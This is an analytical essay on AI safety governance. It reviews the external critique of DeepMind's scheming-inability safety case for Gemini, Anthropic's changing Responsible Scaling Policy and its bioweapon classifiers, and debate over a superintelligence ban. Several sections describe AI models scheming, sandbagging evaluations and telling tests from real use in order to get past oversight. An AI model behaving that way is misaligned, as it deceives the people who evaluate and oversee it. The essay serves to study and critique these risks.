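This is valid, and it gives the developers some room for error. Suppose they are 90% sure that the model lacks *T* and 90% sure that it lacks *A*, and that their errors about the two are independent. If severe harm requires both abilities, the chance that the model has both is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If either ability is enough, the chance that it has at least one is 1 − 0.9², or 19%.

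Phuong and colleagues cited earlier research and compared AI systems with employees to show that an AI needs both stealth and situational awareness to cause harm by scheming. They argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would have to be as skilled as those people. They used five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness to show that Gemini lacks one of these abilities. The stealth tests mostly measure whether a model can pursue a hidden aim while appearing to do its job. Gemini did badly on the most demanding stealth tests and failed most of the situational awareness tests. Phuong and colleagues concluded that a model with such results is "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm by scheming.

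### What a reviewer needs

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six people who each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or about four person-months in total. They had limited contact with DeepMind, which clarified the top claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the natural bias of people writing a safety case for their own product.

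They praised DeepMind for publishing its tests and an unusually explicit argument. But they also found that they lacked most of what they needed to judge it:

| What a reviewer needs to know | What DeepMind had published | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| The purpose of the case and the decision it supports | A model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro that cites the case | Whether anyone relied on the case to decide on deployment, or whether it was only research |
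| The property claimed | The model could not cause "severe harm" | How much harm is severe, and why the case leaves out lesser harm |
| The system | Tests mainly of the model by itself | Whether the claim also covers its tools, memory, monitors and guardrails |
| The environment | "Internal deployment" | Which teams use the model, what for, and who oversees it |
| How long the case stays valid | It covers immediate successors within four months | What change in the model or its use would end it sooner |

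They also wanted developers to say which parts of a case they think are weakest and what evidence would overturn it.

The safety case's purpose determines how much its other gaps matter, although asking about it didn't reveal an error in the argument. The reviewers thought of 14 possible purposes, from supporting a deployment decision to heading off regulation, and held the case to the standard they would expect for a deployment decision. If DeepMind meant it only as a research example, its vagueness about the deployment is much easier to excuse.

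The reviewers did find a flaw when they asked about the system. They described a realistic deployment as having eleven components, including memory, tools, monitors and the people who approve the work. By their account, DeepMind tested only one of these, the language model itself. A model that can't work out where it is running may find the answer in a document it has been given, or remember it from an earlier session. Gemini may therefore have abilities in use that it lacks in the tests.

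The environment matters for a similar reason. "Internal deployment" could mean a few researchers at DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and makes products that billions of people use. The two settings would need different kinds of oversight. The argument that only an exceptionally stealthy model could cause severe harm depends on how good that oversight is.

DeepMind did give a validity period of four months, so the reviewers were asking for more detail. Their request was reasonable because planning, creativity and situational awareness make an AI more useful, so developers are actively trying to build the abilities whose absence is supposed to make the model safe. The four-month period is a guess about how quickly they will succeed. A rule that ended the case when the model passed a particular test, or when it gained memory between sessions, would depend less on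 that guess.

### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Rohin Shah, DeepMind's head of AGI safety, and colleagues described severe harms as those consequential enough to significantly harm humanity. They said that the permanent destruction of humanity counts, a self-driving car crash doesn't, and society should decide about everything in between. Barrett and colleagues replied that society hasn't decided, so DeepMind has to say what its claim covers. For their review, they counted an incident as severe if it caused more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

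The reviewers based these figures on a British government scale and on New York's RAISE Act, which they describe as covering incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. An accident that killed 60 people would count under the act but not necessarily under the reviewers' own definition. DeepMind could easily have chosen a threshold and defended it, though it would be unreasonable to expect it to find the one correct threshold.

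The threshold matters for the most useful part of the review. One of the claims in DeepMind's diagram is that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. The diagram gives "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence for this, but Barrett and colleagues found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph about how well companies have overseen their employees in the past. They therefore looked for counterexamples and discussed two:

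- On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers put the losses in the UK alone at $2 billion or more, though the article they cite says "up to" £2.3 billion.
- On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. It lost more than $460 million.

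Knight Capital's loss was not severe by the reviewers' own definition, because it was less than half of $1 billion. The CrowdStrike failure probably was severe, even if the British estimate is too high, because companies in many other countries also lost money.

The CrowdStrike and Knight Capital accidents refute the claim as written, which doesn't mention intent. DeepMind could answer that its case is only about a model that deliberately works against its developers. But the accidents also make that narrower claim harder to believe. If one mistaken change can pass ordinary checks and cost billions, it isn't obvious that somebody would need exceptional stealth to do similar damage on purpose. The accidents don't show, however, how often ordinary checks would stop a person who was trying to do such damage.

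An appendix to the review contains a better counterexample but barely discusses it. In 2008, the French bank Société Générale announced that it had lost €4.9 billion on bets concealed by one of its traders, Jérôme Kerviel. He acted deliberately and under ordinary supervision, and the loss was several times the reviewers' threshold. DeepMind would have to argue either that Kerviel had top human-level stealth or that it supervises its AI better than the bank supervised its traders, and a reviewer could check either argument against the facts.

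DeepMind itself listed several other problems with the comparison to employees. An AI may work too fast for people to follow, have more opportunities to do harm than an employee, or get less supervision because supervision is expensive. In one of DeepMind's tests, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time. The reviewers listed 20 defeaters, 10 of which DeepMind had already noted. Phuong and colleagues called their own defeaters important but still expected the case to hold in the near future. They didn't estimate the remaining risk or explain why it was acceptable.

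### What it means to fail a test

Barrett and colleagues also asked what the test results show about Gemini's abilities. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests are variations on one problem, in which the model has to notice that it can't finish its task without changing a configuration file. A model might fail because it gives up easily or is bad with tools, even if it has good situational awareness. The reviewers thought the eleven tests amounted to about three distinct ones. They thought two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim and two were weak evidence against it.

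Two of the reviewers then tried to weigh this evidence formally. Confirmation theory compares how likely a result would be if a claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. For the claim that a model lacks an ability, the comparison is:

P(it fails the test, if it lacks the ability) / P(it fails the test, if it has the ability).

Suppose that a model without the ability fails 95% of the time. If a model with the ability would fail 20% of the time, the ratio of the two rates is 4.75, and someone who started out undecided should become about 83% sure that the ability is missing. If a model with the ability would fail 60% of the time, perhaps because the test is too hard or too unlike real use, the ratio is about 1.6 and that person should be only about 61% sure. The disagreement is entirely about whether this second failure rate is closer to 20% or 60%, which can't be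 determined from the formula.

The reviewers ran into the same difficulty. They used labels such as "moderate" and "weak" instead of numbers because they considered the probabilities too subjective and the tests too closely related to one another. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini lacks top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the stealth that would matter in real use. They gave the same pair of verdicts on situational awareness. The exercise made them examine the evidence from different angles, they said, but its outputs "were not directly useful", and they recommend it only if there is time.

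A more serious problem is sandbagging, when a model deliberately does badly on a test. To do this, a model generally has to realise it is being tested. The results are therefore evidence that Gemini lacks situational awareness only if it wasn't sandbagging, and one of the main reasons to think it wasn't is that it lacks situational awareness. Sandbagging could also make the results for both abilities wrong together. The 1% in the earlier example depended on the assumption that such errors were independent, and Bowkis and colleagues warn about the same mistake when AI researchers assemble an overall safety assessment.

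DeepMind had acknowledged sandbagging as a limitation, but the reviewers complained that it had not proved that Gemini wasn't doing it. Proof is too much to ask, but DeepMind could have tried to draw out hidden abilities, or explained how much sandbagging there could be before its conclusion failed. Sandbagging has become a more pressing concern since 2025. The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that models can now tell tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly (cited in Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, 2026).

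One of the reviewers' objections applies to any set of tests. In other industries, they write, a system that could cause severe harm typically needs a failure probability of around one in a billion. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, people can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion would therefore take about three billion tests, or 5,700 years at one a minute. This is a good reason to want other kinds of evidence as well, but it doesn't help a reader judge DeepMind's tests, because it applies equally to careful and careless testing.

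### Faults of form

Barrett and colleagues also checked whether the case followed the rules of Claims, Arguments, Evidence, a standard notation for safety cases. Its guidance discourages "either this or that" arguments, so they marked down the claim that Gemini lacks at least one of the two abilities. The logic is still valid, so this criticism gives no reason to doubt DeepMind's conclusion. Their more important objection is that a model with only one of the abilities might still cause severe harm. If that is right, DeepMind has to show that Gemini lacks both, and the 1% in the earlier example becomes 19%.

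Another rule that sounds just as pedantic but turned out to be useful requires a written argument connecting each piece of evidence to the claim it supports. DeepMind had attached its evidence directly to its claims, without explaining why a model that fails these tests would also lack the ability in real use. The reviewers found the evidence weakest at this missing step.

The reviewers also asked for several documents that are standard in other industries, including a hazard log, which lists each danger with its causes and severity, and a classification of how critical the system is, which determines how rigorous the evidence must be. These documents help engineers avoid omissions, but the absence of a hazard log doesn't show that DeepMind overlooked a hazard. The reviewers also recommended that the company, rather than named employees, should author any safety case it uses for a deployment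 decision. That would make it clearer who is responsible without changing the argument.

For each request that exposed a flaw, the reviewers could describe an answer that would make DeepMind's conclusion less likely, such as a deployment across the whole of Google or a model with memory. It is hard to think of such an answer to a request for a different notation.

### Paper safety

Engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that satisfies the procedure without making anything safer. The standard example is an RAF Nimrod, a military patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, soon after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been completed only the year before. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had missed the key dangers. Many people involved had assumed that the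 Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the safety case largely as paperwork.

Feakins and colleagues worry that AI researchers may make the same mistake. In other industries, engineers start the safety case while designing a system and keep revising it until the system is retired. AI researchers have mostly written about what a developer should show just before release, when it has already made most of the decisions that affect safety. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not because the aircraft don't crash in tests. DeepMind's case fits their description, since most of its evidence comes from testing a finished model.

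They also object that AI researchers justify using safety cases by citing the success of safety cases in other fields, but leave out many of the methods behind that success. Some researchers have proposed turning successful safety arguments into fixed standards, which would remove the flexibility that goal-setting regulators wanted. One published template for AI safety cases links a claim to evidence without an argument, the same fault that Barrett and colleagues found in DeepMind's case.

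It is less clear how much the missing methods would help. Engine designers know from theory and long experience which choices make a blade less likely to break, but AI developers know much less about which training choices make a model less likely to scheme. A record of all their careful decisions therefore might not show that the model is safe. Feakins and colleagues sketch a better safety case, with separate parts for development, deployment and what happens afterwards. These extra parts would strengthen the case only if there were evidence that the measures in each one work.

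They also recognise that risk assessment is unusually difficult for AI. Engineers usually combine the probability of a harm with its severity, but the severity of human extinction seems infinite, so even a negligible probability of it looks unacceptable. Feakins and colleagues suggest requiring risks to be as low as reasonably practicable instead of demanding zero risk, which is impossible. But somebody then has to decide what is reasonable when everyone alive bears the risk, and a company that wants to release its model is badly placed to decide that alone.

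### Greenblatt's alternative

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argues in *Focus transparency on risk reports not safety cases* (2025) that asking for safety cases may encourage bad reasoning, because researchers have to defend a model while under pressure to make their company look good. He would prefer companies to publish risk reports, which collect the strongest evidence for and against danger. A report would cover incidents, broken commitments and employees' views, and outside experts would comment on it. It would not need to reach a conclusion about the level of risk. Anthropic has since adopted risk reports of its own.

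Greenblatt considers the objection that requiring companies only to report evidence demands too little of them, since they control most of the evidence and may avoid looking for more. If a company fails to make a required safety case, the conclusion is that nobody can show the model is safe, which sounds like a reason to stop, whereas a report may conclude that there is no compelling evidence of danger, which sounds like a reason to continue. Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof. But he expects that demanding safety cases will mostly produce bad ones, and he doubts that pointing out their faults will be enough to make anyone act. He would accept a safety case as part of a risk report, where critics could attack it.

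He had explained his pessimism in an earlier post, *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* (2025). By "high-assurance" he meant a case that might show, for example, that a company's total existential risk over its lifetime is below 0.25%. He gave companies less than a 20% chance of making such a case if they developed AI within four years that outperformed top human experts. He thought there was perhaps a 15% chance that all the evidence about scheming would look favourable. Even then, he would put the probability of scheming at around 3%, and the company would need further evidence that favoured safety by about 13 to 1. He didn't expect any company to unilaterally hold back such an AI because it couldn't make the case. He thought a more responsible company probably shouldn't, because it could use its AI to reduce the danger from others.

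DeepMind's case gives some support to each side. DeepMind listed ten defeaters that the reviewers later used, so writing a safety case did not stop it from looking for doubts. But it then reached a conclusion that those doubts should have weakened. DeepMind had expected the case to cover successors for only four months, and the review appeared almost a year after the case, too late to affect the decisions that the case might have supported.

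One advantage of a safety case over a risk report that reaches no conclusion is that its assumptions are easier to test. Barrett and colleagues could test the claim about human oversight against CrowdStrike because DeepMind had written it down as a step in an argument. In a collection of evidence, the same assumption might have gone unstated.

### DeepMind's response

Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply to the review. In December 2025, before the review appeared, Shah discussed outside scrutiny with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Speaking for himself, not the company, he was sceptical of firm safety commitments and preferred outside auditors with a reasonable amount of access. He wanted a few people without company insiders' biases to spend a lot of time on the details. Barrett and colleagues did spend that time, but they had to guess many details that auditors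 with access could have looked up.

OpenAI worked more closely with the reviewers of its report on accidentally grading some models' chains of thought, or written reasoning, during training. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, OpenAI shared a draft early, discussed the problems in detail and changed the text to address the most important criticisms. Barrett and colleagues say that if they had worked this closely with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing descriptions before spending months on the rest.

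A company may have good reasons to keep some of those descriptions secret, since details of its monitoring could help an attacker. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a rule for such cases at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. Researchers would list each safety claim in their paper, along with its scope and the material needed to check it. If the material is too sensitive to publish, reviewers could examine it in confidence. If that is also impossible, the researchers would have to limit the claim to what the available evidence can support.

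The same rule would be useful for DeepMind's safety case. With only the published evidence, its top claim would narrow to something like "Gemini 2.5 Pro did not show top human-level stealth on these five tests". Barrett and colleagues thought the evidence moderately supported this kind of claim. To support a decision about using the model inside Google, DeepMind would also have to describe what the model can access, what it remembers and who checks its work. It could show those parts to reviewers in confidence.

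## Anthropic's if-then commitments, 2023 to 2026

DeepMind's safety case covered one model and its successors for four months. In September 2023 Anthropic had attempted the harder task of writing rules for models that nobody had built yet. Its Responsible Scaling Policy made if-then commitments, which are promises that if a model shows a stated capability, stated safeguards must be in place. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic had to delay the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

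### Safety levels, some of them blank

The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic defined ASL-2 and the stricter ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explained that it was hard to specify the right safeguards for models several generations away, and that it had hoped to fill in the later levels once it knew more about what such models could do. Language models were essentially chat windows in 2023, but less than three years later they could browse the web, run code and operate a computer.

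The first version was more exact about testing. Anthropic had to repeat its tests whenever a model's effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better training methods, had grown fourfold. It also had to design the tests with a sixfold buffer, so that if a model trained with effective compute *C* showed no warning signs, no model would be dangerous before 6*C*. If the buffer is accurate, a dangerous model can't appear before the next test at 4*C*.

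The arithmetic works, but nobody knew how to design a test with a sixfold buffer. A year later Anthropic admitted that it hadn't explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and that its methods couldn't make such predictions with confidence. It had also finished one round of testing three days late. The October 2024 version dropped the buffer and the prespecified tests. Instead, Anthropic would make a positive case that each model was far enough below each threshold, an idea it took partly from safety cases. This better reflected the state of the science, but a positive case is harder to check than a testing deadline, because judging it takes an expert with access to the evidence.

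### Working through the rule on biological weapons

As currently worded, the rule applies to AI systems that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them with catastrophic results. The safeguards are those of ASL-3, which include protections against theft of the model, classifiers (separate models that block dangerous requests and answers), and rewards for outsiders who find ways around the classifiers.

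A model would "significantly help" such a person if it raised their chance of succeeding by enough to matter. Nobody can measure the chance of success directly, with or without the model, because that would mean letting people try to build a weapon, so Anthropic has to use proxies, such as tests of biological knowledge.

The proxies worked well for weak models, since a model that doesn't know the biology can't be much help. Newer models pass most of the tests Anthropic can run quickly and easily, so Anthropic can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing these tests isn't a strong argument that the risk is high either. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity".

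Some invented numbers show how a test can be informative in one direction only. Suppose a dangerous model passes a quick test 99% of the time, and a harmless one passes 90% of the time because it has read the same textbooks. Someone who starts with a 20% suspicion that the model is dangerous should then believe:

| Result | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Before the test | 20% |
| The model fails | 2% |
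| The model passes | 22% |

Ten more tests of the same sort wouldn't help much if they all measure the same knowledge.

To get better evidence, Anthropic supported an extensive wet-lab trial, in which people do real laboratory work. The results were ambiguous, and the trial took so long that more powerful models were available by the time it ended. A slow trial can still show that models have crossed the threshold, because if an old model gave people a lot of help, a stronger one with the same safeguards presumably would too. But it can't show that the newest model is still below the threshold, because that model may give much more help than the one tested.

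Anthropic didn't wait for an answer. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it turned on the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, because, as Anthropic later put it, the company could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic science backgrounds. In practice this replaced one rule with another:

- as written: if the model has the capability, the safeguards must be in place;
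- as applied: unless Anthropic can show that the model lacks the capability, the safeguards must be in place.

The second rule gives an answer throughout the zone of ambiguity, but the company may pay for safeguards it doesn't need. That was tolerable for ASL-3, which Anthropic says it could implement at reasonable cost. The rule is much harder to follow if the safeguard is to stop work for several years. The designers of the A320 also had to choose what the aircraft would do when its sensors couldn't confirm a landing. They chose a lock, which is the correct response in flight but was the wrong one when an A320 landed at Warsaw.

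According to the brokerage Webull, by August 2026 Anthropic was acting as though its models had crossed a threshold for significant help with these weapons. A model crosses a separate threshold, for novel weapons, if it could replace the specialists, perhaps a few hundred people worldwide, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that the tests behind this conclusion may have involved fewer than ten experts, and that only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

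The safeguards are easier to check than the capability, since a classifier is either running or not, but someone still has to check. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its safeguards, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called the most serious item in that month's risk report.

### What version 3.0 did with the old promises

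Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and gave three reasons: ambiguous test results made a weak public case for action, American politics had turned against regulation, and higher levels were expected to require some safeguards that no company could put in place alone. For example, the research organisation RAND says it is "currently not possible" to achieve the level of security meant to stop the most capable state hackers. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 to be easy to satisfy, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

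It split the old commitments up instead:

| Part of the new policy | What it contains | How far it binds Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations for the industry | Capability thresholds, and what every developer should be able to show at each one | Anthropic won't promise to follow them alone |
| Frontier Safety Roadmap | Goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy | Public goals that Anthropic grades itself on |
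| Risk Reports | An assessment of the models' risks every three to six months | Required, with outside review in some cases |
| Commitments about competitors | Delay, in certain competitive situations | Binding when Anthropic judges that the situation applies |

The gap between the first two rows is widest for AI that could automate research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that a developer with such a system make a strong argument that even its own chief executive couldn't use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to record all its critical AI development, have AI search the records for threats, pursue ambitious security research and report on its progress.

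A nonbinding goal can still be well specified. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building, by January 2027, an internal method that finds ways past its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished on 6 October 2026, after comparing the new system with bounties that ran from April to September. The comparison gives critics something specific to dispute, though Anthropic both ran and graded it.

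The promise to delay changed most. Anthropic now commits to delaying a "highly capable" model, roughly one that crosses the threshold for automated research, in two situations:

- it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it can't yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained;
- it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and its own precautions are weaker than theirs.

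If the race is close and one rival is careless, neither applies. Anthropic can still pause and says it would seriously consider it, but it hasn't promised to. It also admits it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. The old condition was hard to judge because nobody could measure the model well enough, and the new one also depends on facts about rivals' unreleased models and private precautions.

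Risk Reports make up for some of this, and are close to what Greenblatt had wanted in place of safety cases. If Anthropic goes ahead with a risky model mainly because others would impose the same risk anyway, it must explain the comparison, describe what it did to seek regulation, and get approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the company to its mission. The policy requires outside review when the Trust asks for it, or when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that readers would need to judge it. Anthropic began outside reviews before the policy required them, and gave reviewers the kind of private material DeepMind's reviewers had lacked. The first review of the section on automated research came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*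 found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

### A threshold of 2 and an estimate of 1.97

Anthropic has revised its policy four times since version 3.0. Version 3.1 stated more clearly that the company may pause whenever it thinks best. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust ask for outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and version 3.3 narrowed the threshold for novel weapons. Version 3.4, from July 2026, requires Anthropic to disclose when it has removed something from a public Risk Report. It was still the current version on Anthropic's policy page in early December.

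In two of the four revisions, Anthropic also tried to repair the definition of automated research. A model meets the definition if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The definition also covers a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automation. Version 3.0 described this as compressing two years of progress into one, which some readers thought might mean doubling researchers' productivity. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in capabilities. The policy now gives the example that if a normal year multiplies effective compute by 9, a year at double speed multiplies it by 9 × 9 = 81.

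This left open what happens if AI greatly speeds up research but other things slow it enough to keep the overall pace the same. Version 3.4 says that the threshold is not met in that case, because the policy is meant to cover a pace that keeps increasing. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Anthropic's August 2026 report said that leading indicators showed progress speeding up by less than a factor of 2. METR, which saw the private version, calculated that the report's own figures implied a factor of 1.97 (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). In the policy's example, the gap between 1.97 and 2 is the difference between multiplying effective compute by 76 and by 81, and nobody can measure AI progress that finely. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July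 posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models hadn't crossed it.

On 10 November Anthropic announced, in a filing for its stock market listing, that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The policy allows this because its wording covers a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect". Zinner considers this sensible because, by the time a trend is visible in test results, the research that caused it is already over, and a safety decision made only then comes too late.

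Adding "or expect" made the condition more useful as a warning but harder to verify, because outsiders have little chance of checking a forecast they can't see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. According to Zinner, the removed material included forecasts for future models.

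### Can a company commit to a rule it may rewrite?

Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later worked on version 3.0 at Anthropic. He argued that a public target changes what a company does if it is both ambitious and achievable. His example was the ASL-3 requirement that safeguards against misuse be hard to get around. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of the policy, which also helped get busy people in many departments to cooperate. He was less happy with the security part of ASL-3, which people could read as either achievable but not very ambitious, or ambitious but out of reach.

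Although ASL-4 had been left blank, staff took it to mean protection against state-backed attackers, perhaps within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve this without something like a pause, possibly for years, and he thought it would be a mistake for Anthropic to pause alone. Anyone who declared that a model had crossed the threshold would have committed the company to something its leaders didn't want to do. Karnofsky thought this pressure was bad for honest risk assessment.

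This is the best argument for the change, and the zone of ambiguity makes it stronger. When the evidence is unclear and the company judging it also bears the burden of a "yes", the company will tend to answer "no". Karnofsky's remedy was to make a "yes" less burdensome. Another would be to have someone else judge the evidence. Version 3.4 says that third parties should ideally decide whether a developer's argument for safety is good enough.

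Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company even if its leaders later changed their minds. He argued that if the leaders can rewrite the rule whenever they think a pause is a bad idea, then the real condition for a pause was always their opinion, and Anthropic should have presented the policy as a statement of its current intentions. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that he had been answering people who claimed the policy didn't specify when Anthropic would pause. He said the text had specified this clearly, and that whether Anthropic might later change it was a separate question.

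Hubinger is right about the text, which also explained how it could change. The 2024 version, quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, let the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes for the board to approve. But Habryka's objection is about what the promise was worth, and a precise condition doesn't answer it. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, Anthropic also amended the security standard to no longer cover sophisticated insiders. Its main reason was that theft by a few employees mattered little to the threats in question. Still, when a company changes a rule just before it takes effect, outsiders can't easily tell whether the change is a correction or an excuse.

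Karnofsky said that changing the policy had been difficult and had taken a year from when he began pushing for version 3.0 in February 2025. He also said that a unilateral pause had never been a core goal. METR's original proposal had suggested an escape clause that would let a company continue if reckless rivals were racing ahead, provided it told its employees, its board and the authorities that it was no longer scaling safely. Habryka answered that if the promise had always depended on other companies, Anthropic could have written that down.

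Karnofsky considered whether Anthropic should have kept the old rule until it had to invoke such an escape clause. He didn't think this would obviously have been wrong, but decided against it. Keeping the old rule seems the better choice for anyone who wants future commitments to be credible. To invoke an escape clause, a company has to announce that the danger has arrived, and people can then ask whether the exception really applies. Rewriting the rule in advance avoids that announcement under the old terms, although version 3.4 does require Anthropic to acknowledge significant risks in its reports.

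Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, takes the thresholds seriously but not literally. If a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, he expects Anthropic to change the threshold or find a way around it. If a model is obviously dangerous but below the threshold, he expects Anthropic to act as though it had crossed. He doesn't object to every relaxation, since a rule that nobody may ever relax would have to start out weak. But he thinks companies should sometimes make real sacrifices to keep a promise that now looks foolish, and he doubts that anyone currently knows how to make if-then commitments hold. He is more positive about the Risk Reports, from which he had expected little, because Anthropic disclosed a lot of alarming information that it could have kept to itself.

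### What the thresholds achieved

The people who asked for thresholds in 2023 were right about the next generation of models. Anthropic's rule on biological weapons described a danger about twenty months before the company had to act on it, and engineers used that time to build classifiers that might not otherwise exist. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such frameworks from the largest developers.

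Anthropic had also hoped the thresholds would persuade governments to act when models reached them, but they did not. It is hard for a company to convince others that its model is dangerous when the company isn't sure itself.

If critics had demanded a complete list of ASL-4 safeguards in 2023, Anthropic would have had to guess, and it soon abandoned several of the details it did supply. Critics could fairly have asked what the company would do if its tests were inconclusive, who would decide, and how much notice it would give before changing the rule, because none of those answers required knowledge of future models. Anthropic worked out what to do about inconclusive tests only when its own results became ambiguous. It kept the final say on the other two matters inside the company.

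On 30 November 2026, less than three weeks after the filing, Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the company's recent actions as voluntary first steps towards legislation he proposes for the whole industry. Until there is such a law, Anthropic can end the pause whenever it chooses.

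## The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence and the demand for details

Amodei wants a law that slows the most advanced AI. A year earlier, in October 2025, the Future of Life Institute had asked for something more drastic in one sentence. It is a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technology, and its Statement on Superintelligence appears in full in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The signatories want "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to stay in place until there is:

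- "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably";
- "strong public buy-in".

A short preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The text does not specify what counts as developing it, who would enforce the ban, or who would decide that scientists agree. More than 32,000 people had signed by the time Zvi Mowshowitz wrote about the statement in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and people with very different politics, such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

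Two letters from 2023 suggest that detail can have drawbacks. In March, the same institute called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. An outsider could have checked whether companies complied. In May, the Center for AI Safety published a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It named no policy, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed it. Mowshowitz complains that people have used the more specific letter ever since to mock anyone who worries about AI. He places the 2025 Statement between the two.

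### Ball's objection

Dean Ball had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan before moving to a think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation. He called the Statement counterproductive and silly, and said any workable version of it "would not feel nice to sign".

Ball's reasoning starts from the conditions for lifting the ban. He argued that scientists can't agree that superintelligence is safe without studying it, so somebody has to build at least large parts of it. If the law forbids everyone else to do this, governments have to set up what he called a "sanctioned venue and institution", in a post quoted by the Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing*. Governments already have armies and police, and giving them sole control of superintelligence too sounded to him like "the worst possible way" to build it.

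This is a better objection than a plain complaint about vagueness. A permanent ban needs only a description of what it forbids, but a ban with conditions for lifting it also needs some way of meeting them. Ball said he would have stayed silent if the Statement had said "we shouldn't do this ever". He was worried by "until proven safe" because he couldn't see how existing research would continue. That phrase is Ball's own, and the consensus the Statement requires can rest on something weaker than proof. But he could still ask which experiments would produce that consensus and who would be allowed to run them.

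Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, endorsed Ball's view and called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter. Mowshowitz, who signed it, thinks it covers only work with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence. He argues that most of the loudest opponents don't expect superintelligence for years, so if they're right, the prohibition would barely affect AI development for now. Two well-informed readers therefore disagreed about whether the signatories wanted to stop nearly all AI research or almost none of it.

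### An aim before a method

Mowshowitz also collected the replies. The blogger Scott Alexander defended stating an aim before anyone has a method, arguing that people can work out specific plans once they know that many others share their concern. He also questioned Ball's assumptions about what a ban would look like, and asked why even Ball's version would be worse than doing nothing. Ball accepted a comparison with the abolition of slavery, but thought the Statement implied a different policy from the one Alexander described.

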